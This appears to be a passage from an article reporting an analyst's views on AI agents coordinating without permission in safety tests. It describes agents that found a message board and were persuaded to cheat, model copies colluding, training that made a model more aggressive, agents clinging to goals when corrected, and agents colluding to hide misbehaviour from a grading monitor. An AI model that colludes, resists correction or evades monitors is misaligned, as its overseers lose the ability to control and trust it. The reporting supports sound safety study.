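This explanation is plausible but unproven. Anderson calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative, because OpenAI had switched off some of its monitoring for the tests and it wasn't clear how much safety training the agents had received. The agents that found the message board may also have already been looking for ways to cheat, which would have made them easier to persuade. Anderson notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. He thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, and that confirming this would help show how readily different kinds of training lead to the behaviour.

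Anderson warns that attempts to prevent conflict, collusion and poor coordination can work against one another. Training agents to work together makes them better at large jobs but may also make them better at colluding. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution might discourage blind deference, but agents could then claim credit for others' work or hide their own to stop others from doing the same. Training them to resist exploitation could make them more aggressive, as Anthropic's business training seems to have done with Opus 4.7, and could also make them cling to their current goals when a person tries to correct them.

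A developer could add another model to watch for bad behaviour and penalise it. Anderson doubts this would be enough, because agents could learn subtler versions of the behaviour, as they could with checks for lying, or even collude to hide it from the model that grades them.
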